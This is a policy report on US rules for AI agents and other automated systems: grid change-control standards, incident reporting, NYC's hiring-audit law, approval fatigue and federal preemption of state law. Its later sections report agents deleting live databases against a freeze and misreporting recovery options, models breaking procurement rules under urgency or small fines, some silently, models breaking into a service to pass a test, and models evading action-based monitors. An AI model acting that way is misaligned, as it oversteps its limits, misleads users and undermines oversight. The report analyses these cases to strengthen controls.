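Providers could adopt the notification rules from 4 July 2026. Those on the older Rev5 route, which uses the NIST controls, must follow them from 1 January 2027, with a grace period until 1 June. Those already certified under the newer 20x route must also comply from 1 January, but their grace period ends at the first independent assessment started after that date. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *FedRAMP Releases Its Consolidated Rules for 2026* (2026), providers must also send agencies quarterly reports listing transformative changes and any reported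 incidents.

### Changes to the power grid

The electricity sector has some of the strictest rules on system changes. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes reliability standards for the high-voltage grid, and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) approves them, which makes them mandatory in the United States. CIP-010 is the standard that covers configuration changes.

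The older version, CIP-010-4, requires a utility to keep a baseline record of each covered system's operating system or firmware, installed software, open network ports and security patches. The utility must authorise and document any change that departs from this baseline. This approach works for physical machines that change a few times a year, but poorly for virtual machines, which software may create and delete many times a day.

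FERC (2026) approved the replacement, CIP-010-5, in March as part of a package meant to let utilities use virtual machines securely. The order took effect on 26 May 2026, and the standard becomes mandatory on 1 July 2028, the start of the first quarter that begins at least 24 months later. A utility can adopt it early only at 6, 12 or 18 months after the order took effect. The first of these dates was 26 November 2026, so an auditor should now check which version a utility is using.

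NERC's *CIP-010-5* drops the baseline and covers changes that alter how a cyber security control behaves. For the systems in scope, a utility must:

1. authorise the change;
2. test it before it reaches a live high-impact system, except in defined emergencies, and document the results;
3. verify the source and integrity of any new software, where a method is available;
4. verify that the change did not weaken the affected security controls;
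5. check high-impact systems for unauthorised changes at least every 35 days, and investigate any that it finds.

The utility must keep evidence of all this for three years. The standard doesn't apply to utilities that have only low-impact systems, or to most local distribution equipment.

An agent that edits the firewall around a power plant's control system clearly makes a covered change, since the standard's examples include changes to network access. Telling the plant to halve its output probably isn't a covered change, because every security control still works as before. The cut in output could do more harm, but the rules on operating the grid are in other reliability standards.

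CIP-010-5 also leaves room for automation. NERC's examples of acceptable evidence of authorisation include change records "authorizing systems to automate changes". A utility could therefore approve an agent once and let it make many changes. NERC wrote this for a package about virtual machines, where conventional software makes predictable changes from fixed templates. An agent may respond differently to the same situation, so its approval is a much weaker guide to what it will do. An approval that named the permitted devices, types of change and expiry date would be far better evidence than one that named only the agent.

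The 35-day check was also designed for slower work. An agent could open a port by mistake after one check and close it three weeks later, before the next. Utilities that use agents should compare live settings with approved ones every few minutes, which ordinary software can do cheaply.

CIP-010-5 requires this monitoring only "per system capability". A utility whose equipment can't do it may decide for itself that the exception applies and use another safeguard. FERC worried that regulators would not know how often utilities used the exception. It ordered NERC to set clear criteria, to make utilities report each use, and to send FERC an annual summary, but it did not require prior approval. A utility shouldn't use the exception to connect an agent to equipment whose changes it can't monitor.

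Another standard, CIP-004, requires training and a check of identity and criminal history for people who have electronic access to these systems. Since a utility can't run a criminal history check on an agent, the sensible reading is that anyone who can instruct the agent has access through it, and the utility should check and train those people.

NERC has not issued a reliability standard specifically on AI. As Energy Central points out, drafters wrote almost all the CIP standards before generative AI became important, and the standards are neutral on it. According to Schlottmann's *Integrating AI into Compliance Programs*, NERC told the Energy Department in comments that AI could support grid operations, planning and security and that NERC would monitor the risks, but these comments create no requirements for utilities.

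NERC has also drawn up a roadmap for its security standards. Texas RE (2026), one of NERC's regional bodies, presented a risk ranking that puts attacks on AI tools 18th, behind end-of-life systems and a shortage of cybersecurity staff. The low rank may be fair for attacks, but the entry doesn't cover unintentional errors by an agent. A NERC vice president told the American Public Power Association that conditions on the grid are changing faster than the standards. *2025-06 Project Update* (Johnson, 2026) shows that NERC was already drafting CIP-010-6 in May, two years before its predecessor becomes mandatory.

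### Guidance on AI in industrial control systems

A mistaken change to operational technology, the equipment and software that run physical processes, can burst a pipe or burn out a motor, while a mistake on an office network can often be undone. In December 2025, CISA and eight other US and foreign agencies published advice on this risk, titled *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*.

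CISA's AI guidance has four principles: understand AI, consider whether to use it in a given setting, set up governance, and build safety and oversight into the systems that use it. Wills applies these principles to power plants in *CISA's AI Guidance to Power Plants*. Companies use AI in these plants to spot faulty equipment and help operators decide faster. The risks CISA names include models of a physical process that drift over time and AI that bypasses safety processes.

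Change control can easily miss drift. Suppose a water plant uses a model to set its chlorine dose. Over two years, the river's chemistry changes and the model's recommendations get worse, although nobody has edited the software. CM-3 and CIP-010 both start with a change to a system, and here there hasn't been one. The plant needs to test the model regularly against laboratory samples and set a hard dose limit that the model can't alter.

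The guidance is voluntary, like the joint advice on agents that followed in May 2026. It is most useful to water systems, factories and other operators that have no equivalent of CIP-010. They can use it to justify spending on a manual fallback or a separate safety controller.

### When an operator must report an incident

Operators of critical infrastructure have their own reporting duties, which mostly depend on whether the event was a security incident.

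The broadest reporting law is the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022. It gives covered operators 72 hours to report a substantial cyber incident to CISA and 24 hours to report a ransom payment. These duties start only when CISA's final rule takes effect. CISA proposed the rule in April 2024, missed the October 2025 statutory deadline for finalizing it, and moved its target to May 2026. Operators can check whether the final rule is in effect to determine whether either reporting deadline is binding.

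The underlying definition of an incident covers events that jeopardise a system or its information "without lawful authority". If an attacker uses prompt injection to make a hospital's agent delete patient records, the attacker clearly had no authority. If the agent merely confuses two databases, as in the earlier example, the hospital could argue that no cyber incident occurred. If the agent gets around a block, the better view is that it acted without authority, even though it was the hospital's own agent, because the hospital had denied it access.

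Utilities already report cyber incidents under the standard CIP-008-6. ReliabilityFirst, another of NERC's regional bodies, explains in *Technical Talk with RF* (2026) that these reports go to CISA and to the industry's information-sharing centre. The standard covers malicious acts and suspicious events, so an agent's innocent mistake may fall outside it. But utilities must also report certain grid disturbances on other forms, and must report a large enough blackout whatever its cause.

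Cloud providers that serve federal agencies have their own deadlines for incident communications. In April 2026, FedRAMP proposed replacing a uniform one-hour limit with deadlines that vary by certification level and impact, according to Mondaq's *FedRAMP Solicits Public Comment on Overhaul to Incident Communications Procedures*. A provider should check the final text before changing its procedures.

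During an outage, staff often won't know whether an agent made a mistake or an attacker was controlling it. The safest plan is to treat the event as a possible attack until the logs show otherwise, and to count the reporting deadline from when someone first has good reason to suspect an attack.

### State and federal texts that do mention AI

Montana's Right to Compute Act (SB 212), which Governor Greg Gianforte signed in April 2025, mainly limits government by requiring restrictions on the lawful private use of computing to be narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. But it also requires deployers to develop a reasonable risk management policy when a "critical" AI system wholly or partly controls a critical infrastructure facility. The policy must consider NIST's AI Risk Management Framework or another recognised standard, and a plan prepared under federal requirements counts as compliance.

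This is a light duty. An operator can meet it after the system is already running, and it requires neither human approval nor logging of changes. It is also unclear how far the duty covers agents on computer networks. An agent that opens and closes a dam's gates controls the facility, but one that edits the firewall in front of the gate controls does so only indirectly. In the second case, the operator would need to study the act's definition of a critical AI system to tell whether the duty applies, though writing a short policy is easier than arguing about the definition.

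The American Legislative Exchange Council, which drafts model bills for state legislators, has promoted a similar act, and legislators in states including New Hampshire and Ohio have proposed their own versions. These versions can differ on infrastructure, and a state could adopt the right to compute without the infrastructure section, so an operator outside Montana should check whether its state's version includes one.

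California's SB 833, by Senator Jerry McNerney, was much stricter. It would have required state agencies that run critical infrastructure to have a person monitor a covered AI system in real time and approve its plans and actions before it carried them out. It would not have covered private utilities. The Senate passed the bill in 2025, but it stalled in the Assembly and appears to have died when the two-year session ended in August 2026.

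SB 833 is the clearest example of a law that would require human approval of an agent's changes to infrastructure. Such approval would be sensible and practical for an agent that proposes ten changes a day to a dam's control network, but it would work poorly for one that blocks attacks within seconds, because the attack could finish before the reviewer opened the request. A better rule would let agencies approve narrow emergency actions in advance if staff could quickly reverse them.

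Senator Warner's bill S. 4728, the *Combat Emerging Threats to Critical Infrastructure Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 10 June 2026), would require CISA to update the government's plans for all 16 of the country's infrastructure sectors within a year of enactment and revise them at least every two years. Nextgov's *Warner proposes overhaul of critical infrastructure cyber plans as AI threats rise* (2026) describes the existing plans as long outdated.

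*Warner Introduces Bill to Update Our Country's Cybersecurity Plans* (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, 2026) cites Anthropic's Claude Mythos, a model that can find and exploit security flaws, as one reason for the bill. The bill would require cybersecurity plans to address attackers who use AI against operators, and sabotage of the AI systems that operators use. Its list of threats does not include mistakes by agents, but the list is not exhaustive and CISA could add them. The bill has not become law, and it would place no direct duty on operators or their agents.

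### When agents write and review the changes

Several of these rules depend on an authorised person. Federal drug-manufacturing rules, for instance, let only "authorized personnel" change master production records in a computer system. An agent isn't personnel, but a drug maker could argue that it is merely a tool of the employee who started it, like a spreadsheet. That argument works when the employee sees and accepts the particular change, but it is weak when the employee only told the agent to "fix the batch errors" and didn't review the result, because the agent then chose what to change.

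It is more reliable to name a person for each level of authority, with one person owning the agent and its permissions and another approving changes or types of change. An organisation that can only name a service account when an auditor asks who authorised a change has a problem under almost any of these rules.

Separation of duties is harder to apply to agents. It usually means that nobody should both make and approve a change, so that one dishonest or careless person can't do damage alone. Many teams now have one agent write a change and another review it. The two agents are formally separate, but they may run on the same model, read the same misleading file and be controlled by the same administrator.

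Suppose an agent proposes 400 changes a day and four of them are harmful. An independent reviewer who catches 90% of the harmful changes would let through 0.4 a day. A reviewing agent built on the same model might share the weaknesses that caused the errors and miss 70% of the harmful changes. It would let through 2.8 a day, seven times as many. These figures are invented, but a company can measure what share of errors its own reviewer misses by planting known errors and counting how many the reviewer finds.

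Using a different developer's model for the review should help, as should giving the reviewing agent information that the writing agent didn't have. But neither measure stops an administrator who can edit both agents' instructions from pushing through any change alone. For changes that could cause serious harm, a person who doesn't control either agent should approve the final plan.

At 400 changes a day, the agent would propose 2,000 in a five-day week. An approval board that meets for two hours a week would have 3.6 seconds for each, so it would in effect approve them unread. The rules don't require a board to review every change. CM-3 lets an organisation decide which changes to control and when its board meets, and CIP-010-5 lets a utility authorise automated changes.

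The board can therefore approve types of change in advance, with limits that software enforces. It might let the agent add servers up to a fixed number but never delete a database or open a port to the internet. If advance approval covered 95% of the changes, the board would have 72 seconds for each of the remaining 100, which is still too little for anything complicated. The organisation would then have to add reviewers, narrow the agent's task or slow the agent down. A cap on the number of changes awaiting approval would slow it automatically, because it would have to stop proposing changes until people had dealt with the backlog.

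## How approvals, assessments and audits fail in practice

New York City was the first jurisdiction in the world to require bias audits of commercial AI systems, according to *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024). Its law on hiring tools took effect in July 2023, and researchers and state auditors have since checked how well it works. There is also good recent evidence on human approval, mostly from people who use coding agents. Impact assessments are harder to judge because Colorado's requirement never applied, California's is too new, and outsiders see little of what federal agencies write in theirs.

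### What Local Law 144 requires

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* allows an employer to use an automated tool to screen people for a job or promotion only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The employer must post a summary of the results on its website and tell candidates who live in the city about the tool at least ten business days before using it. The penalty is up to $500 for a first violation and up to $1,500 for each later one, and each day of unlawful use counts as a separate violation.

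Under New York City's Local Law 144, an auditor compares how often a hiring tool selects people from different groups. In the city's example, a tool selects 412 of 797 white applicants (52%), the highest rate of any racial group, and 170 of 390 Black applicants (44%). Dividing the second rate by the first gives an "impact ratio" of 0.84. As a rule of thumb, federal agencies treat a ratio below 0.8, or four-fifths, as evidence of possible discrimination. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer could publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool without breaking this particular law.

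The example leaves out 250 people whose sex or race the employer didn't know. If just 22 of them were Black applicants whom the tool rejected, the ratio would fall below 0.8. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, found the same problem in real audits. They collected all 116 they could find up to November 2024 and concluded that missing demographic data could often be hiding a violation of the four-fifths rule.

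The city's rules on auditor independence are reasonable. An auditor can't have helped to build or use the tool, and can't hold a direct financial interest in the employer or the vendor during the audit. The employer still hires the auditor, as a developer would under the FRONTIER Act. But the law's main weakness is that the employer decides whether its tool needs an audit.

### Employers decide whether the law applies

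The law covers a tool only if it "substantially" assists or replaces human judgement. The city's rules limit this to three cases: the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions.

Suppose two employers buy the same tool for scoring applications. One gives the score 40% of the weight and splits the rest equally between an interview and a work sample, so it needs an audit. The other gives all three the same weight. It needs no audit as long as the score can't overrule the other two, even though the tool and its biases are identical. Applicants usually have no way to find out the weights.

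In autumn 2023, Wright and colleagues had 155 Cornell University students search for audits as a determined job applicant might, for up to 30 minutes per employer. Across 391 employers, the students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. Of the 267 employers with open jobs in New York City, 14 (about 5%) had posted an audit.

These figures are three years old, and the sample leaned towards employers that hire Cornell graduates. More importantly, they don't show that the other 95% broke the law. An employer with no audit on its website might not use such a tool, might have decided that its tool falls outside the definition, or might have commissioned an audit and hidden the result. The researchers call this "null compliance", where nobody outside the company can tell whether it complied. Of the 26 employers that replied to the researchers, 23 said the law didn't apply to them.

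Employers also have a reason not to publish their results. A bad ratio is evidence for anyone who wants to sue for discrimination, while the penalty for one violation repeated every day for a year is at most $547,500, and only if the city notices. Several auditors told researchers in a companion study that clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. Of the 386 ratios in the published reports, only nine were below 0.8. It is more likely that employers with bad results didn't publish them than that most hiring tools are fair, because the same auditors said that many, perhaps most, of the tools on the market fail the four-fifths test.

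Other rules also let organisations judge whether they are covered. A federal agency decides for itself whether an AI output is a "principal basis" for an action, and the Small Business Administration reported no high-impact uses while it was testing a fraud detector. A Colorado lender will first decide for itself whether a score "materially influences" its decisions. Somebody has to make these judgements, and the organisation knows its own systems best, but the duty has little force when the organisation can exempt itself without telling anyone or writing down why.

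M-25-21 partly solves this by requiring an agency to give written reasons when it decides that a use presumed to be high-impact isn't. Local Law 144 has no such requirement. If employers had to file a signed one-page statement naming each hiring tool they consider exempt and explaining why, the city could at least check a sample.

### How the city enforced it

In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller published a review that called New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law "ineffective" in its first two years, from July 2023 to June 2025, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had found one problem in 32 companies' audits, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits.

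Those 32 companies had all published audits, so they were probably among the more careful employers. The comparison shows that the department missed problems in documents it reviewed, but not how many employers failed to publish a required audit.

The department mostly waited for complaints. The Comptroller's staff tested the city's 311 helpline by phoning in complaints about hiring tools, and 75% of the calls never reached the department. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the helpline told one caller to complain to the employer that was allegedly breaking the law.

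Mayuga told the City Council in June 2025 that the department had not received a significant number of complaints, was not expert in AI or discrimination, and had received no new resources for the job (*Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*, 2025). Her point about resources is a fair defence of the staff. But the low number of complaints is poor evidence of compliance, because most of the test calls were misrouted and a rejected candidate may never learn that a tool was involved.

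The department agreed to adopt ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised clearer instructions for complaints, more technical help and better reviews of audits. But it declined to research why complaints were so rare, to set up a process for finding violations without them, or to fully investigate the potential violations the Comptroller had found. It said there was no evidence of widespread non-compliance, but it was unlikely to find any without looking beyond complaints.

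WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the department has since gained more money, more staff, a research division and a new commissioner, Sam Levine, who previously ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. Algorithmic decisions are among its priorities, and the law firm advises companies to inventory their automated hiring tools. The City of New York's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) also orders a study of how such tools affect employees. Neither the department's changes nor the study alters who decides whether a tool is covered, so the best sign of progress would be the department asking employers that have posted nothing to explain why.

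### People who approve what the machine suggests

A reviewer can examine a case carefully and still defer to an AI system. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms to rate, with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system, some of them deliberately wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated about 80% of the images correctly when the suggestion was right, but 20% when it was wrong. Experience reduced the effect but didn't remove it, as the most experienced radiologists still fell from 82% to about 46%. This was a test, not clinical work, but the result is a warning for any rule that relies on a qualified reviewer, such as Colorado's right to human review.

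The problem for reviewers of coding agents is instead the number of requests. An agent may ask for permission before each command, so a long task can mean hundreds of prompts. Anthropic's August 2026 post *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* says users approve 97% of these prompts.

That figure doesn't show how many approvals were unread. Most commands are harmless, and a careful reader might approve 97% of them too. A better test is whether people notice a dangerous command when one appears. Hyrax, a software vendor, describes an experiment in which Anthropic put dangerous commands in front of human testers:

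| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Dangerous commands shown | 1,053 |
| Stopped by people | 143 (13.6%) |
| Stopped by an automated classifier | 937 (89%) |
| People's success early in a session | About 17% |
| People's success after 50 or more prompts | About 5% |

Anthropic benefits if customers trust the classifier, since business customers who use auto mode produce about 25% more code changes, according to the same post. Testers may also pay less attention than an engineer whose own database is at risk. But even if real engineers caught three times as many dangerous commands as these testers, they would still miss more than half. Fatigue explains only part of the result, because people missed about five in six dangerous commands even at the start of a session.

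Approval prompts are part of the problem. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had let the agent proceed without asking. In 31, including some of those 80, the prompt gave the user too little information. For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever the script contains.

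People seem to review an agent's work better when they see a whole plan. Hyrax reports that Claude Code users reject 39% of plans, compared with about 3% of individual prompts. Some of those rejections will be about taste rather than safety, but they suggest that people read the plans. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) compared the designs on the market and found that most approval prompts show a single line of the raw command, the least informative format. For infrastructure, this is a good reason to ask for approval of a saved Terraform plan rather than of each command.

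### Confining review to risky changes

Some legal scholars doubt that human oversight can work for agents at all. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) argue in *Regulating AI Agents* that the oversight duties in the European Union's AI Act suit agents badly, because the Act assumes that a system's effects pass through a human user, and agents are built to work largely without one. American drafters have made the same assumption. California's failed SB 833, for instance, would have required a person to approve an agent's actions before the agent carried them out.

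Their argument is stronger when an agent acts quickly and its actions can't be undone. If an agent deletes a database that has no backup, a later review can only establish what happened. Requiring approval in advance avoids this problem, but the evidence above suggests that people who must approve every action soon start approving almost any request.

The usual proposal for reducing the number of reviews is to have software let safe actions through, block clearly dangerous ones, and send a small number to a person who has time to read them. In May 2026, *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* described this kind of risk screening as the only approach that promised both low fatigue and high security, but found no product that used it. By August, Claude Code's auto mode did something close to this for most individual and team subscribers. If its classifier blocks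 three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, the tool goes back to asking the user. Auto mode remains optional for large enterprise customers and those who use Claude through cloud providers, so many of the organisations with the most to lose still have to choose whether to use it.

This reply is mostly right, but it depends on how well the software recognises risk. In Anthropic's test, the classifier missed 116 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 11%. It did far better than the human testers, but that is too many misses if one mistake could shut down a water plant. Risk also depends as much on the target as on the command. The commands to delete a test database and a live one can look identical apart from the database's name.

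*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners decide what to permit, proposes that permission prompts show whether the user could recover from an action, so that people don't treat all actions of the same type as equally risky. Organisations can apply this idea without a new product. They can let agents make changes that staff can undo in a minute, and check those changes afterwards. If nobody can undo a change, a person should have to approve the full plan, and the agent's credential alone shouldn't be enough to make the change.

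### Three cases of damage to live systems

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, an investor who runs the software community SaaStr, was building an app with an agent from the coding company Replit. He had told the agent to freeze all changes, but it deleted records from his live database, then wrongly told him that he couldn't restore them. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said that the deletion was "unacceptable and should never be possible", and that the company had begun to separate development databases from live ones automatically.

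Lemkin's freeze was an instruction, and the system had no permission control to enforce it. A backup existed, but he relied on the agent that had caused the damage for information about it, and that information was wrong. Staff need to know how to restore a system without asking the agent.

Amazon had a similar problem with its own coding agent, Kiro. In December 2025, a service that shows customers their cloud costs failed in one of Amazon's regions in mainland China. The Financial Times reported in February 2026 that the interruption lasted 13 hours, and that engineers had let Kiro make changes and it deleted and recreated the environment. Amazon publicly replied that the cause was user error, not AI. It said that an engineer's role had broader permissions than expected, and that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool. Amazon has since required a second person to review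 access to live systems.

Amazon's explanation is reasonable, but the case is no less relevant to agents. An agent that inherits an engineer's role also inherits every mistake in that role's permissions, and it may use a permission the engineer had forgotten. Permission was missing here too, as was approval by a second person, which Amazon added afterwards.

The third case is Grigorev's course platform. He never read the plan, and he also lacked a separate backup, which he needed because the command that deleted his database deleted his automatic backups too. A backup protects against an agent only if the agent's credential can't delete it.

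None of these accounts is neutral, because Replit and Amazon were explaining failures of their own products and Grigorev was describing his own mistake. Companies also have little reason to publish cases that customers never noticed, so these three well-known incidents can't be used to estimate how often this happens. They still show which control failed. In all three, the agent had a credential that could destroy something important, and a tighter permission would have prevented the damage even if everyone involved had been just as careless.

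### When agents break the rules they are given

Lemkin's freeze raises the broader question of how far an organisation can rely on written instructions. *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (Okamoto, Erol and Erol, 2026) tested this in August 2026 with twelve models, including ones from OpenAI, Google, Meta and several Chinese companies. Each model played a purchasing assistant at a simulated company and had to choose a toner cartridge supplier. Its instructions mentioned an environmental regulation that favoured certified suppliers. The cheapest certified supplier charged $5,200, and the cheapest uncertified one charged $2,800 and delivered sooner.

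The study varied the wording of the rule and what the model was told about enforcement, and ran each combination 25 times. Across these basic conditions, the most compliant model chose a certified supplier 89.5% of the time and the least compliant 43.5%. When the instructions stated the rule as a command and mentioned no penalty, ten of the twelve models complied every time.

Adding a small fine made some models comply less often. Google's Gemini 3 Flash fell from 100% compliance to 34% when its instructions mentioned a $2,400 fine and said that an audit was unlikely to catch the company. With a large fine and a likely audit, compliance returned to 100%. The researchers compare this to a study of daycare centres, where parents collected their children late more often after the centres introduced a fine, apparently because they saw it as a price.

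Deadlines had the largest effect. When an employee said the purchase was urgent, no model obeyed the rule more than 9% of the time. This test used a weak version of the rule, stated as a fact rather than a command and paired with the small fine, so the result overstates how often models would disobey a clear order. But adding an instruction to follow all laws "regardless of user request" fully restored compliance only in Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 Flash. Asking a model to double-check its answer often led it to correct a violation.

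The models only recommended a supplier for a toner purchase, which is different from changing a firewall. Most were also smaller or cheaper than the strongest models now available, which may behave differently. But an agent that manages infrastructure will often work under this kind of pressure, because outages are urgent. If its instructions say to get approval before changing the live network, a message from an engineer such as "the site is down, fix it now" may be enough to make it skip that step.

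An organisation should therefore write its rules as commands, leave out the size of the fine, and test the particular model under time pressure before relying on it. It should also enforce the important rules outside the model, through permissions. But permissions have limits too. Participants in *Let the Agent Do It?* described agents that stayed within their permissions but did more than anyone had asked. The study also notes that agents are built to look for another route when someone refuses a request. OpenAI's models did this on a much larger scale in July 2026, when they broke into Hugging Face to pass a test.

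### Why the log of actions matters more

In the toner experiment, Okamoto and colleagues classified 6,743 violations and found that the model's stated reasoning mentioned the regulation in 96% of them, so a supervisor who read the reasoning would have had a good chance of noticing. In the other 4%, the reasoning gave no hint of the violation. Two of the most obedient models had the highest rates of these silent violations, so a company can't assume that an obedient model is also easy to audit.

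Supervisors may not be able to rely on this openness for long. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reports that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning, and that recent models more often escaped detection by a monitor that saw only their actions.

If the reasoning is missing, an investigator has to reconstruct events from the agent's actions. The affected system can log the command, the credential and the result without relying on the model to explain itself. An investigator often can't tell from this log why the agent acted, and the institute's second finding is a reason not to expect a live monitor to catch everything from actions alone. But the log can show that an agent opened a port at 02:10 without approval, which is enough to close the port, revoke the credential and ask who gave the agent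 that permission.

### Telling a working control from a paper one

A reviewer who asks only for documents will mostly learn how well an organisation writes them. It is better to ask for evidence that a control has changed something, or to watch the control work.

| Control | Sign that it works | Sign that it exists mainly on paper |
|---|---|---|
| Decision that a rule doesn't apply | A signed note gives the reason for each exempt system | The organisation reports no covered systems and has no notes |
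| Impact assessment | It predates the launch, and someone narrowed or delayed the use because of it | It recommends nothing, or predates the agent's current permissions |
| Independent audit | The report says what the auditor couldn't see and how many records it left out | The organisation publishes only a favourable summary |
| Human approval | Reviewers see a full plan, sometimes refuse, and catch planted errors | One person approves dozens of changes seconds apart |
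| Permission | A forbidden action fails when a tester tries it with the agent's credential | The limit appears only in the agent's instructions |
| Backup | Staff have restored a system from it recently, and the agent can't delete it | Nobody has tried to restore anything |
| Log | It contains a change that the reviewer picked from the cloud provider's records | The operator chooses which entries the reviewer sees |

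Some of these signs are hard to interpret. A reviewer who refuses many changes may be careful, or may be working with a bad agent. Fast approvals are fine for changes that staff can easily reverse. Planting errors is a more reliable test than counting refusals or timing approvals, as long as the reviewers don't know when to expect them.

Tests of permissions and backups can cause an outage, so staff should run them on a copy of the system with the same settings. If the organisation has no such copy, that is worth recording too, because it means the agent's changes also reach the live system untested.

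## Planning while federal law may override state law

A company can build a control to comply with a law and then find that the law no longer applies. Colorado's legislature, for example, repealed the state's impact assessment requirements, but much of the remaining uncertainty comes from the federal government. Since 2025, President Trump, federal agencies and some members of Congress have repeatedly tried to override state AI laws. As of early December 2026, Congress has not passed a statute that does so.

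### Three ways to displace a state law

Under the Constitution, a valid federal statute overrides state law that conflicts with it. Congress can state this in a clause that names the kinds of state law the statute overrides. Lawyers call this express preemption, and the outcome of disputes about it depends mostly on the clause's wording.

A federal statute can also override state law without such a clause, through conflict preemption, if nobody can obey both or if the state law obstructs Congress's purpose. Suppose a state required a person to approve every change to a power plant's network. The federal grid standard CIP-010-5 lets utilities authorise automated changes but doesn't require them to, so a utility could obey both rules by having a person approve every change. To escape the state rule, the utility would have to argue that human approval obstructs the purpose of the federal standard,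 which is harder to prove.

The third way needs no federal statute. A company or the federal government can ask a court to strike down a state law for violating the Constitution, for instance by restricting speech or burdening interstate trade too heavily.

An executive order can't displace state law on its own, because it only instructs the executive branch. A president can tell the Justice Department to sue, tell agencies to attach conditions to grants where a statute allows it, and ask Congress for a bill. The state's law stays in force unless a court blocks it, Congress overrides it or the state changes it. Agency rules can displace state law, but only within the powers Congress gave the agency.

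### The attempts since 2025

In 2025, Republicans in Congress tried to put a ten-year moratorium on state AI rules into President Trump's tax and spending bill. Under the Senate version, states that kept regulating AI would risk losing broadband money, and The Texas Tribune (2025) reports a dispute over whether the amount at risk was only $500 million or far more. The moratorium was eventually shortened to five years, but it would still have blocked at least 200 state laws, from bans on deepfakes to rules for self-driving vehicles, according to a count by the consumer group Public Citizen cited in Bloomberg Government's *State Policymakers On Guard Against Future Federal AI Preemption* (2025).

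Members of both parties opposed the proposed moratorium on state AI laws. CFO Dive reports that 17 Republican governors asked congressional leaders to remove it. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, negotiated a compromise with Senator Ted Cruz of Texas, then withdrew from it. On 1 July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip out the moratorium (Andrews, *US Senate abandons proposed state AI law moratorium as compromise falls through*).

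By November, Republicans were circulating similar language again (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*). This time they hoped to pass it as part of the annual defence bill. Senate Majority Leader John Thune acknowledged that this was "controversial" (Fox News, *Artificial intelligence will be a ‘fundamental infrastructure’ for every company*), and the attempt failed.

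President Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) describes the order's two main tools. It required the attorney general to set up a task force solely to challenge state AI laws in court, and it made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for the part of their federal broadband grants not spent on building networks. The funding restriction makes such a law expensive for a state to keep, so a deployer in a state that depends on this money should watch for a repeal.

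The order also called for a recommended federal statute that would not override state laws on child safety, most data-centre infrastructure, or states' own purchase and use of AI. These exceptions apply only to the recommendation, so they don't stop the task force from suing over a state law on one of those subjects.

The White House published its legislative framework on 20 March 2026, asking Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". On 1 July, the FTC voted 2–0 to seek comment on a policy statement under which a law like Colorado's would be "impliedly preempted" to the extent that it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme. That argument is weak against Colorado's new act, because a lender can send a refused applicant an explanation within 30 days, as the act requires, without violating the FTC's ban on deceptive practices. EPIC, a privacy group, told the FTC that the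 agency has no authority to preempt state law at all. That probably goes too far, since a valid FTC rule can override a state law that contradicts it, but a policy statement isn't a rule and doesn't bind courts.

The order doesn't seem to have discouraged many legislatures. States were increasingly regulating AI six months after it was issued, according to ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026).

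### The lawsuit against Colorado

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued Colorado's attorney general on 9 April 2026 over the state's 2024 act. Squire Patton Boggs' *The Colorado AI Act Hits a Wall* (2026) lists claims under the First Amendment, the doctrine that limits state burdens on interstate commerce, due process and equal protection. xAI argued that the act's provisions on algorithmic discrimination would make developers rework their models' outputs to fit the state's views. Two weeks later the federal government moved to join the case, its first action against a state AI law under the December order. The court agreed, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado’s Algorithmic Discrimination Law*.

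The Justice Department made only the equal-protection claim. It alleged that Colorado was forcing companies to prevent unintentional disparities by race and sex while exempting some discrimination meant to advance diversity.

On 27 April, a magistrate judge stayed enforcement of the act at the joint request of xAI and Colorado, without deciding which side was right. HR Dive (2026) reports that xAI was to file a motion for an injunction or an amended complaint within 28 days of Colorado adopting either implementing rules or a replacement law. If the 28 days ran from 14 May, when Governor Polis signed the replacement law, the deadline was 11 June. But Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* ties the motion to the end of the attorney general's rulemaking, which was still unfinished in early December. On 29 November, Broadband Breakfast still treated a court ruling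 as something to watch for.

A company hoping that *x.AI LLC v. Weiser* will delay Colorado's new act would need to check the docket for a challenge to that act, because the April stay concerned the old one. Jenner & Block also describes the attorney general's promise as one not to enforce the act against xAI, so it gives little protection to a bank or an employer.

A new challenge would have fewer grounds because the replacement act dropped the duty of reasonable care against discrimination, the main target of the equal-protection claim. xAI could still argue that the required notices and documentation compel speech, but courts have long accepted many similar factual disclosures, including the reasons lenders give when they refuse credit. Deployers should assume that the act will take effect on 1 January 2027.

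### What the bills would displace

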